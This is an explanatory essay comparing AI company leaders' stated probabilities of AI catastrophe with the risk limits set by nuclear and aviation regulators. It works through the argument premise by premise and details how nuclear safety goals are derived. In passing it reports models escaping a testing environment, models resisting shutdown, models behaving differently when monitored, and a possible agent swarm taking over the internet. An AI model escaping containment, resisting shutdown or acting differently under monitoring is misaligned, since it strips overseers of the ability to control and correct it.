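# AI Company Leaders' Stated Catastrophe Probabilities and Society's Limits on Acceptable Risk

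## The comparison and the argument built on it

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, says makers of large aircraft should show that a failure severe enough to destroy the plane has a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour.

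People who compare such figures usually conclude that AI companies, by their own leaders' estimates, are running a risk that no safety regulator would allow in another industry. The comparison reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which covered the episode, remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

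The gap between the numbers is enormous, but they measure different things. Amodei gave a personal judgement about the whole future of a technology, without specifying a date. The aviation figure covers one kind of failure in one type of aircraft during one hour of flight, and engineers have to support it with an analysis of the aircraft's systems. Any conclusion drawn from comparing the two depends on a few definitions and an argument with several steps.

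### Frontier developers and p(doom)

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can handle a wide variety of tasks instead of a single one such as playing chess. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts a system as "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the boundary moves as the models improve. California's legislators needed something easier to check, so they used computing power in *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

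The informal term p(doom), which borrows the mathematical notation for probability, refers to someone's personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Some people mean literal human extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Neither of these requires extinction, since a civilisation could collapse and later recover, and humanity could lose control of its future with most people still alive. Two people may therefore both answer "10 percent" while disagreeing a good deal, or give different numbers only because one counts outcomes besides extinction.

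A more careful term is "stated probability", meaning a chance of AI catastrophe that a named person has given in public, together with any event and time span that person attached to it. The event is especially important because some legal definitions of "catastrophe" set a much lower bar than extinction. California law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Extinction would kill more than a hundred million times as many people as an incident that barely met that threshold.

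### Likelihood, severity and time

Safety regulators use "risk" to cover both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, whereas in everyday speech "risky" may mean only one of these. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed the country's nuclear power stations, defined risk as "the chance and the consequences taken together". HSE also insisted on a third component, the event itself. Nobody can give a probability or a severity without first saying what might happen, and many p(doom) figures don't specify this clearly.

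The more severe a harm is, the less likely it must be for a regulator to accept the risk. The FAA, for instance, allows a failure that causes slight discomfort to be about a million times as frequent as one that destroys the aircraft. A risk limit is a stated combination of likelihood and severity above which a regulator or company will not let an activity go ahead.

Frontier developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes as the usual tool. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, a company might tighten its security once a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The threshold determines when the company adds the safeguard, but it doesn't specify how likely an attack is before or after that.

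A probability of harm also has to be stated for a period of time. Annual risk is the chance that a harm happens within one year, and cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at some point over a longer span. If the annual risk stays at 1 percent, the chance of getting through n years unharmed is 0.99 to the power n, so the cumulative risk is about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. The regulatory limits in this comparison are set per year or per hour of operation, while the AI figures are cumulative. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and Amodei's has no stated period.

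Risk figures also differ in whose risk they describe. Individual risk is the chance per year that a particular person exposed to an activity dies from it. HSE pointed out that a national average for hang-gliding deaths is meaningless, because the risk falls on the people who go hang-gliding. Societal risk is the chance per year that an activity kills at least a given number of people in one event.

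A hypothetical example shows why regulators need both measures. Suppose one factory kills one of its thousand neighbours every year, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an explosion that would kill all thousand of its neighbours. Both average one death a year, and every neighbour faces the same individual risk of about one in a thousand, but only the explosion could wipe out a whole community. HSE observed that people take such an event more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident also causes wider disruption and raises questions of public accountability. Extinction is the most extreme case. Because it would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of being killed by AI is at least as high as the yearly chance that AI causes extinction.

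### Absolute and relative standards

An absolute standard applies to a developer regardless of what its competitors do, while a relative standard ranks the developer against them. If one company ran a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival ran 10 percent, the rival would be safer by a relative standard, but both would fail an absolute limit of one in a million. Calling a firm "the safest AI company" is a relative judgement that could be true at any level of risk.

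The companies' own safety rules also make comparisons with competitors, using marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer or model adds to what would exist without it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in their safety frameworks to marginal risk measured against rivals' models. A company might relax its safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones, reasoning that the total risk would hardly change. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Ziosi and colleagues raise the related worry of a "boiling frog", in which the total risk can climb unnoticed if every company measures itself against a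 baseline that keeps shifting.

A company's marginal risk can be negative. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 percent without the company and 19 percent with it, perhaps because its safety research helped everyone, its marginal risk would be minus one percentage point. The remaining 19 percent would still far exceed an absolute limit on total risk.

### The argument in five premises

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has put the comparison into numbers. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he took the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown to be one in ten million per year. He set the limit for extinction lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion, because extinction is worse than a meltdown. He concluded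 that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow." He argued similarly that month in testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that humanity would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year, and that nothing the company chiefs say suggests the real figure is anywhere near that.

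Russell's multiples imply an extinction risk of about one in a thousand per year, roughly equivalent to a 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century. Dividing 10 percent directly by his limits would instead put the risk at ten million to a hundred million times those limits. How the calculation treats time can alone change the result a hundredfold, although the risk far exceeds the limits either way.

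Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders and senior staff of frontier developers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.
2. Society holds lesser harms to far lower odds, with limits in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals that lie between one in ten thousand and one in a billion.
3. The two kinds of number are comparable.
4. Neither AI's benefits nor anyone's consent justifies a laxer limit for AI.
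5. A developer answers for the risk it helps create.

Therefore, no such developer is acceptably safe.

The conclusion sets an absolute standard that applies even to the most careful company, so evidence that one developer is safer than the others does not refute it. However, someone could agree that no developer is acceptably safe and still think that a particular company should continue, because its withdrawal would leave the field to worse ones.

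The word "acceptably" also needs care, because HSE distinguishes acceptable risks from tolerable ones. People will take an acceptable risk more or less as it is. They will live with a tolerable risk for the sake of certain benefits, provided that someone controls it properly and keeps reducing it where possible. Many licensed industrial plants pose risks that are tolerable but not acceptable in this strict sense, and an AI developer could be in the same position. The argument has real force only if it shows that the developer's risk is not even tolerable.

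### Where each premise is open to objection

Premise 1 reports what AI company leaders have said, and the objections to it concern what they meant and whose statements were selected. The leaders may not have had the same event in mind, and a vague phrase about things going badly is weak evidence of what a leader believes about extinction. Not all leaders share the 10 to 25 percent range. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

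Premise 2, the claim about society's limits, is open to objections about its scope. The limits vary widely, even within one industry. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear rules under which a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" only below one in a million. People also choose some much larger risks for themselves. HSE put the yearly chance of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about 1 in 100. And the limits concern accidents at plants and aboard aircraft, so anyone setting a limit for extinction has to extrapolate, as Russell did. He told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

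Critics of premise 3 object to the kind of number involved. A cumulative chance with no end date does not convert neatly into a yearly or hourly rate. The source of the numbers is a bigger problem. The FAA wants manufacturers to justify the assumptions, data and techniques behind their calculations, and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, has given an estimate of 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios. Koessler and colleagues also call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and advise companies to let them inform decisions but not determine them. Russell testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction, partly because nobody understands how the systems work, according to PC Gamer.

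Someone can accept all the numbers and still reject premise 4, which is a moral claim. Regulators have long considered benefits when deciding what risk is tolerable, and Axios reported that Amodei paired his 25 percent with a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well". The dispute over consent is about who may take such a gamble on other people's behalf. HSE noted that people demand far lower levels of risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it. In Forster's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell tells the news agency AFP that governments neglect their duty if they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

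Premise 5 raises the question of responsibility. A company may reply that its share of the risk is small, that others would build the same systems anyway, or that its presence makes a catastrophe less likely. These are all claims about marginal risk, and a developer can make them while agreeing that the total risk is far too high. The stated probabilities are not enough to assess these claims, because they are mostly estimates for AI as a whole. Amodei's 25 percent described the future of the technology, and dividing it between Anthropic and its rivals would require working out how much of the risk each company causes.

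## What AI company leaders have said

The range of 10 to 25 percent in premise 1 comes largely from statements by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Evan Hubinger, who works there; and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, which makes the Grok models. Other heads of frontier developers have warned about AI in strong terms without giving a probability. The table below lists the best-known statements.

| Who | When and where | Figure | Event | Time span |
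|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | July 2023, Fortune conference | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | None |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025, Axios summit | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026, Bloomberg interview | 10–25% | Civilisational collapse (the interviewer's words) | None |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Reported in June 2025 | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity (Axios' definition) | None |
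| Sundar Pichai, chief executive, Google | 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | No number | "p(doom) scenarios" | None |
| Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | Remarks from 2015 to 2023 | No number | Extinction, "end of the world" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | World Economic Forum podcast | No number | None named | None |
| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | August 2026, Fortune interview | "Not zero" | Human extinction | None |
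| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead, Anthropic (staff) | September 2026, social media post | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

Hubinger's is the only figure with both a definite event and a deadline.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei gave an early figure on 10 July 2023, at a Fortune magazine conference in Utah. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that a Fortune journalist asked him whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He didn't say what "this" covered. Earlier in the session he had sorted AI's dangers into three stages: bias and misinformation in the short term, then misuse of models in fields such as biology, and in the long term systems so autonomous that people might struggle to stop them. He saw a risk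 to humanity's existence only at the far end of the last stage, and advised against "freaking out" about it yet.

The 25 percent figure dates from 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news site Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) at a summit in Washington. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave the 25 percent figure and the 75 percent chance of a very good outcome. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, so a reader could take his answer as an estimate of extinction risk. Other outlets interpreted it more broadly. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* included badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems", while the headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* mentioned job losses and security risks. Amodei discussed job losses elsewhere in the conversation, but his answer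 to VandeHei named no specific outcome.

Amodei's two figures add up to 100 percent, which lends some support to the broader reading. They leave no room for a mediocre or moderately bad future, so either he thinks such futures are practically impossible or he was roughly dividing all possible futures into good and bad. The second seems more likely. In that case, the 25 percent includes a good deal besides extinction and is only an upper limit on his estimate of extinction, which could be 20 percent or 1 percent.

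Amodei probably did not become more alarmed between 2023, when his estimate was "10% or 20%," and 2025, when it was 25 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already reported his range as 10 to 25 percent three months before the summit, so he may have quoted the top of that range there.

Amodei (2026) described AI's dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but cautioned that he didn't mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He wrote that AI might advance more slowly than he expected, and that some or all of the risks might never materialise. He called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, though he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been in 2023. His concerns for civilisation begin with "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work independently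 for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought such a model could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Any probability of catastrophe he gives presumably depends on how likely he thinks it is that someone will build one.

In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (June 2026), an extended Bloomberg interview, the journalist Emily Chang told Amodei that he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10 to 25 percent. Amodei did not dispute the range or the phrase, which was Chang's. He attributed the danger to the nature of the technology and to the number of countries and companies that might develop it, and argued that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it.

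Chang then said he wouldn't board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. Amodei agreed, called 25 percent "too high", and said the goal was to make it much lower. He accepted the comparison with aviation and did not claim that the present risk was tolerable. He also pointed out that even an airline ten times safer than its competitors couldn't guarantee that its planes would never crash. That is a fair reply to someone demanding zero risk, but aviation regulators require only that the risk be extremely small.

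### Other executives

Axios reported that Elon Musk would put p(doom), which it defined as the probability that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) destroys humanity, "as high as 20%". That wording suggests the top of a range, and Axios did not say on what occasion he gave the figure or what time span it covers. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk said he thought AI would most likely turn out well, but he gave no percentage. He also said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen, a remark about his feelings toward the risk rather than its size.

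Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has not given a number in the remarks that people usually quote. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, he called himself optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but added that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The 10 percent figure from that conversation is Fridman's estimate, not Pichai's. Pichai also argued that the higher the risk becomes, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. He seems to have used "underlying risk" to mean the danger before people respond to it, so even a percentage for that risk would not have been his estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

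Sam Altman's best-known warnings don't include a percentage either. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later he said in public that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, "most likely" means a probability above 50 percent, but the remark was closer to a quip than an estimate. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and that the world was heading for its best period ever. Any percentage attributed to Altman should be supported by a direct quotation, and none of these remarks provides one.

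Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken about the uncertainty without giving a number. On a podcast from the World Economic Forum, he said that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the host described as AI smarter than humans at just about everything, would put people in "uncharted territory". In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Royle (2026) asked Hassabis's colleague Lila Ibrahim about human extinction in August 2026. "It's not zero," Ibrahim said, and anything beyond that would be "just me guessing". Her answer is compatible with both one chance in a billion and one chance in two, so it neither supports premise 1 nor counts against it.

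Ibrahim, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show that they took extinction seriously as a possibility, but not that they expected disaster, as people sometimes infer. The statement gave no probability, and someone who put the chance at 1 percent could have signed it as readily as someone who put it at 25 percent.

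Royle's article also gave Amodei's 25 percent a more precise meaning than he did. She summarised it as the chance that "the future (i.e., our existence)" goes really, really badly. She added the words in brackets, which turn a statement about the future of AI into one about human survival.

### Coxon, Hubinger and the view from inside

The most clearly defined figure came from an employee, Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation on 7 September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes the post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they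 believed no rival would act as responsibly.

Hubinger backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He presented his figure of more than 10 percent as a personal view. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting it to do what its developers intend) and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. His 10 percent estimate is therefore a forecast about systems that companies may build over the next ten years, a condition that many retellings omitted. The estimate would presumably fall if companies did not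 build them.

Even so, Hubinger's statement is stronger than Amodei's. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent must also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at any time above 10 percent, since extinction is one such catastrophe. But a high chance of catastrophe doesn't imply a high chance of extinction within ten years, so we can infer very little from Amodei's 25 percent about how he would answer Hubinger's question.

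Two other Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon without giving figures. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the executives' private estimates may be no lower than Hubinger's. However, this is one employee's impression of his colleagues, and it is no substitute for figures from the executives, who haven't given any.

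Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the same week. He saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Axios reports that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, and that in that case "most people could die". Christiano gave no percentage for any of these events.

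In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories, and Nolan counts more than 1,300. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, so concern about the pace of development extends well into senior management, though few senior managers have given a probability of catastrophe.

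Jan Leike made a complaint similar to Coxon's when he left OpenAI in May 2024, but Lichtenberg notes that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's total. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen in 2026 because of anger about data centres. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's larger audience is therefore not evidence that his warning was more accurate than Leike's.

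### Statements since the episode

Later in 2026 Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. US law requires a company doing this to publish a prospectus describing the risks to investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported in late September that the company planned to warn in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and to mention models that resist being shut down. Anthropic also acknowledged that a model's safety is hard to assess when the model may know that someone is monitoring it.

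Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in rival SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The wording about existential risk describes what AI "could" do, which commits the company to the view that such a catastrophe is possible but does not give a probability.

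Ortutay also reports that Amodei predicted in September that within six to twelve months, AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (AI systems that act on their own) that could take over the entire internet. He gave a time span but no probability, the reverse of his answer at the Axios summit. He was also describing an ability that AI might gain, which might never be used.

### Are the numbers marketing?

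Many commentators suspect that AI companies talk about doom because it makes their products seem powerful and their caution seem valuable. Axios reported that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since it came weeks before an IPO that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Michael Froman had already raised a similar suspicion in March 2025, while hosting Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, when he suggested to him that a cynic would call Anthropic's commitment to its mission "all marketing".

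Some evidence suggests that a reputation for caution helps an AI company commercially. Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's stance was helping it win over large businesses. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), engineers, investors and corporate buyers see Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders similarly told prospective shareholders that they had created the company in large part to help the world realise AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

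In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), Amodei answered critics such as Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, by saying that his warnings were a call for society to respond, not "doom marketing". He has also said that caution has cost Anthropic money. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that cutting off access to its models in China had cost several hundred million dollars, and that withholding a model called Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities had hurt the company commercially. Both claims come from an interested party. A company that withholds a model can also lose sales while gaining attention by announcing that the model is too dangerous to release.

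The dates of these warnings are better evidence of sincerity than anyone's account of their own motives. Altman published his warning about superhuman machine intelligence before OpenAI existed. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. People who held these views before they had anything to sell probably didn't invent them as a sales pitch, although they may later have found them good for business.

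Leaders of most of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, which is also evidence against the idea that talk of extinction is simply good marketing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta once described fear of an AI takeover as more hysterical than valid. Huang has compared AI to a microwave oven. This evidence is limited, since a young company trying to stand out may benefit from warnings that would only alarm an established company's shareholders. But Altman's public tone grew more cheerful as OpenAI grew, which suggests that commercial pressure can push executives to play the danger down as well as up.

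The theory that these warnings are marketing fits staff statements less well than executives' statements. Coxon quit his job and accused his employer of acting irresponsibly. Shortly before a share sale, Hubinger told the public that the company had no plan for controlling the technology it was racing to build, which would be an unusual marketing message. The prospectus is weak evidence on either side, because Anthropic had a legal duty to disclose its risks and a thorough list helps to protect a company if investors later sue.

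The stronger version of the charge is that the leaders don't believe what they say about catastrophe. The evidence counts heavily against that, at least for Amodei and for the staff who spoke out. The weaker version, that they believe it and also benefit from saying it, is harder to dismiss. The benefit could affect how often they raise the subject or which end of a range they quote. Amodei's choice of 25 percent over 10 on a public stage might be an example, though it might equally have been the number that came to mind.

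Both sides of this dispute tend to overestimate how much sincerity matters, since an estimate can be accurate or badly wrong whether or not the person giving it has a financial interest. The evidence on motives does establish that at least some of the people building frontier AI have continued to build it while considering a catastrophe likely enough to worry about. Nolan reports that Marks attributed this to commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors would build it first.

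## How nuclear regulators decide what risk is tolerable

Nuclear power is a natural comparison for AI because a reactor accident could kill people who never chose the risk, and because regulators had to decide what was safe enough before they had seen many accidents. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in August 2025, describes regulators' early approach. They imagined severe accidents, required several layers of protection against them, and judged the remaining risk acceptable without estimating it.

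US and British regulators have since published figures, and premise 2 relies heavily on them. The American figures are goals, set at a fraction of the risks people already face. The British scheme combines a ceiling on each person's risk with a legal duty to keep reducing risks that fall below it.

### The American safety goals

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC state its safety philosophy explicitly. The following year, the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety drew up trial figures by comparing nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. For the same amount of electricity, it proposed that a nuclear plant cause no more than 10 delayed cancer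 deaths, with a goal of fewer than two.

The NRC took a different approach in the policy it adopted in 1986, after a two-year trial. Its general aim was that people near a plant should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". Two numerical goals, which the NRC calls quantitative health objectives, make this more precise:

- Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death that an average person living within a mile of the plant already faces from other accidents.
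- The plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes among people living within ten miles.

The NRC chose 0.1 percent by judgement. It considered this low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but said a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had argued for 1 percent. The distances also affect how strict the goals are. Early drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have spread the same number of deaths across far more people and made a plant look safer.

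The goals leave out several things that matter for a comparison with AI. Both numerical goals cover individual risk, not societal risk, so a plant beside a city can meet them as easily as one in a desert. They also don't cover contaminated land, although NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that it can do major harm to society. The 1983 version excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks, but forecasts of AI catastrophe often include deliberate misuse.

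### How engineers calculate the risk

Nobody can check the cancer goal by counting deaths. Among a million people living near a plant, about 2,000 would die of cancer each year anyway, and the goal would allow about two more. The Breakthrough Institute's *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* argues that detecting such a small increase would require monitoring millions of people for decades. The NRC sponsored a pilot study of cancer near nuclear sites, but no full study followed because a clear answer was unlikely.

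Regulators therefore rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of parts, operators and safeguards to estimate how often an accident would happen. The NRC explains in a technical report on its targets that a full assessment has four steps. Analysts calculate how often each possible chain of failures would damage the reactor core, then whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and what that would do to people nearby. The results become less certain with each step.

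The first step is mostly multiplication. Suppose a reactor loses its main supply of cooling water once every ten years, and the emergency pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts. The reactor would lose both about once in 10,000 years. A second pump with the same failure rate would reduce that to once in ten million years, but only if the two pumps fail independently. If both run on the same electrical supply, and that supply fails once in 10,000 attempts, the reactor would lose all cooling about once in 100,000 years, a hundred times as often as it would with independent pumps. Britain's HSE describes how an assessor who finds such a shared weakness might require one pump to run on electricity and the other on steam.

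These calculations depend on judgement wherever good data are missing. HSE considered human error especially difficult. Analysts have reasonable data on slips and lapses, but much less on cases where operators misunderstand what the plant is doing. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency core cooling. HSE thought that good design could keep such factors from raising the probability of a large release more than tenfold. Software was also difficult to assess, because engineers could not test every combination of inputs. In 1992 HSE did not accept claims that a computerised safety system failed less often than about once in 10,000 demands.

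HSE also warned against taking an overall figure such as one in a million literally. Such a figure means that an accident is roughly a hundred times less likely than something people can judge from experience, such as being killed on the road in a given year.

### From health goals to reactor targets

A full assessment for every regulatory decision would take too long, so the NRC uses two simpler measures. Core damage frequency is how often an accident would severely damage the reactor's fuel, and its benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could evacuate, and its benchmark is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

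White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, retraces the arithmetic that links these benchmarks to the health goals:

| Step | Early death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk that the average American already faces | 5 in 10,000 (accidents) | 2 in 1,000 (cancer) |
| 0.1 percent of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Chance that the assumed worst-case release kills a given person nearby | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
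| Highest frequency that meets the goal | 1.7 in 100,000 per year | 5 in 10,000 per year |
| Benchmark after rounding down | 1 in 100,000 (large early release) | 1 in 10,000 (core damage) |

The fourth row is the second row divided by the third. If a release would kill 3 percent of the people within a mile, and their average yearly risk must stay below 5 in 10 million, the release can happen no more than 1.7 times in 100,000 years. The figures in the third row come from an assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia. In the cancer calculation, NRC staff also assumed that the containment would fail in every core damage accident.

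White considers these assumptions extremely cautious. The accident behind the cancer calculation accounted for less than 0.2 percent of Surry's estimated cancer risk. His figures for early deaths add up to a risk of about 1.6 in 100 million per year for Surry's neighbours, about one-thirtieth of the goal.

The core damage benchmark is older than this derivation. The advisory committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 in 1980, six years before the NRC adopted its final health goals. The arithmetic shows that meeting the benchmark should be enough to meet the cancer goal, but it isn't where the number came from. The early release benchmark is more closely tied to the health goals, since NRC staff worked backward from existing risk assessments when they proposed it in 1997. The 1986 policy also suggested a limit of one in a million for any "large release", but the staff never found a practical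 definition of "large" and concluded that the limit would be far stricter than the health goals.

Core damage is also much less severe than the catastrophes that AI company leaders discuss. The Three Mile Island accident melted a large part of a reactor core, but the containment held back most of the radioactive material. Even so, Stuart Russell's limit of one in ten million per year for a meltdown is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage.

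A safety goal tied to other risks loosens if life becomes more dangerous. White reports that the US rate of accidental death rose from 5 to 6.8 per 10,000 people between 2016 and 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Updating the calculation would raise the allowed risk of early death from reactors by about a third. The NRC has historically used the fixed rates in the table, which avoids this problem.

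### The Reactor Safety Study and the accident record

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed for the NRC, was the first full probabilistic assessment of commercial reactors. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its executive summary compared the risk of death from a hundred reactors to the risk from meteorites, which critics said was falsely reassuring.

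The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed the general method but could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates and that its summary described the full report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

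The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It began with a minor fault that operators made worse, and the study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. The accident therefore strengthened the case for the method, particularly for finding weak points, but it did not show that the study's overall numbers were right.

Nuclear power plants worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that time caused severe core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is about one accident per 7,000 reactor-years, or one damaged reactor per 4,000. Both rates are higher than the NRC's benchmark of one per 10,000 reactor-years, at which two accidents would be expected on average over the same period.

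Three accidents instead of the expected two could easily be bad luck. If every reactor had run exactly at the benchmark, the chance of at least three accidents would have been about one in three. However, the record is hard to reconcile with much lower rates. At an average rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been only about 1 in 900.

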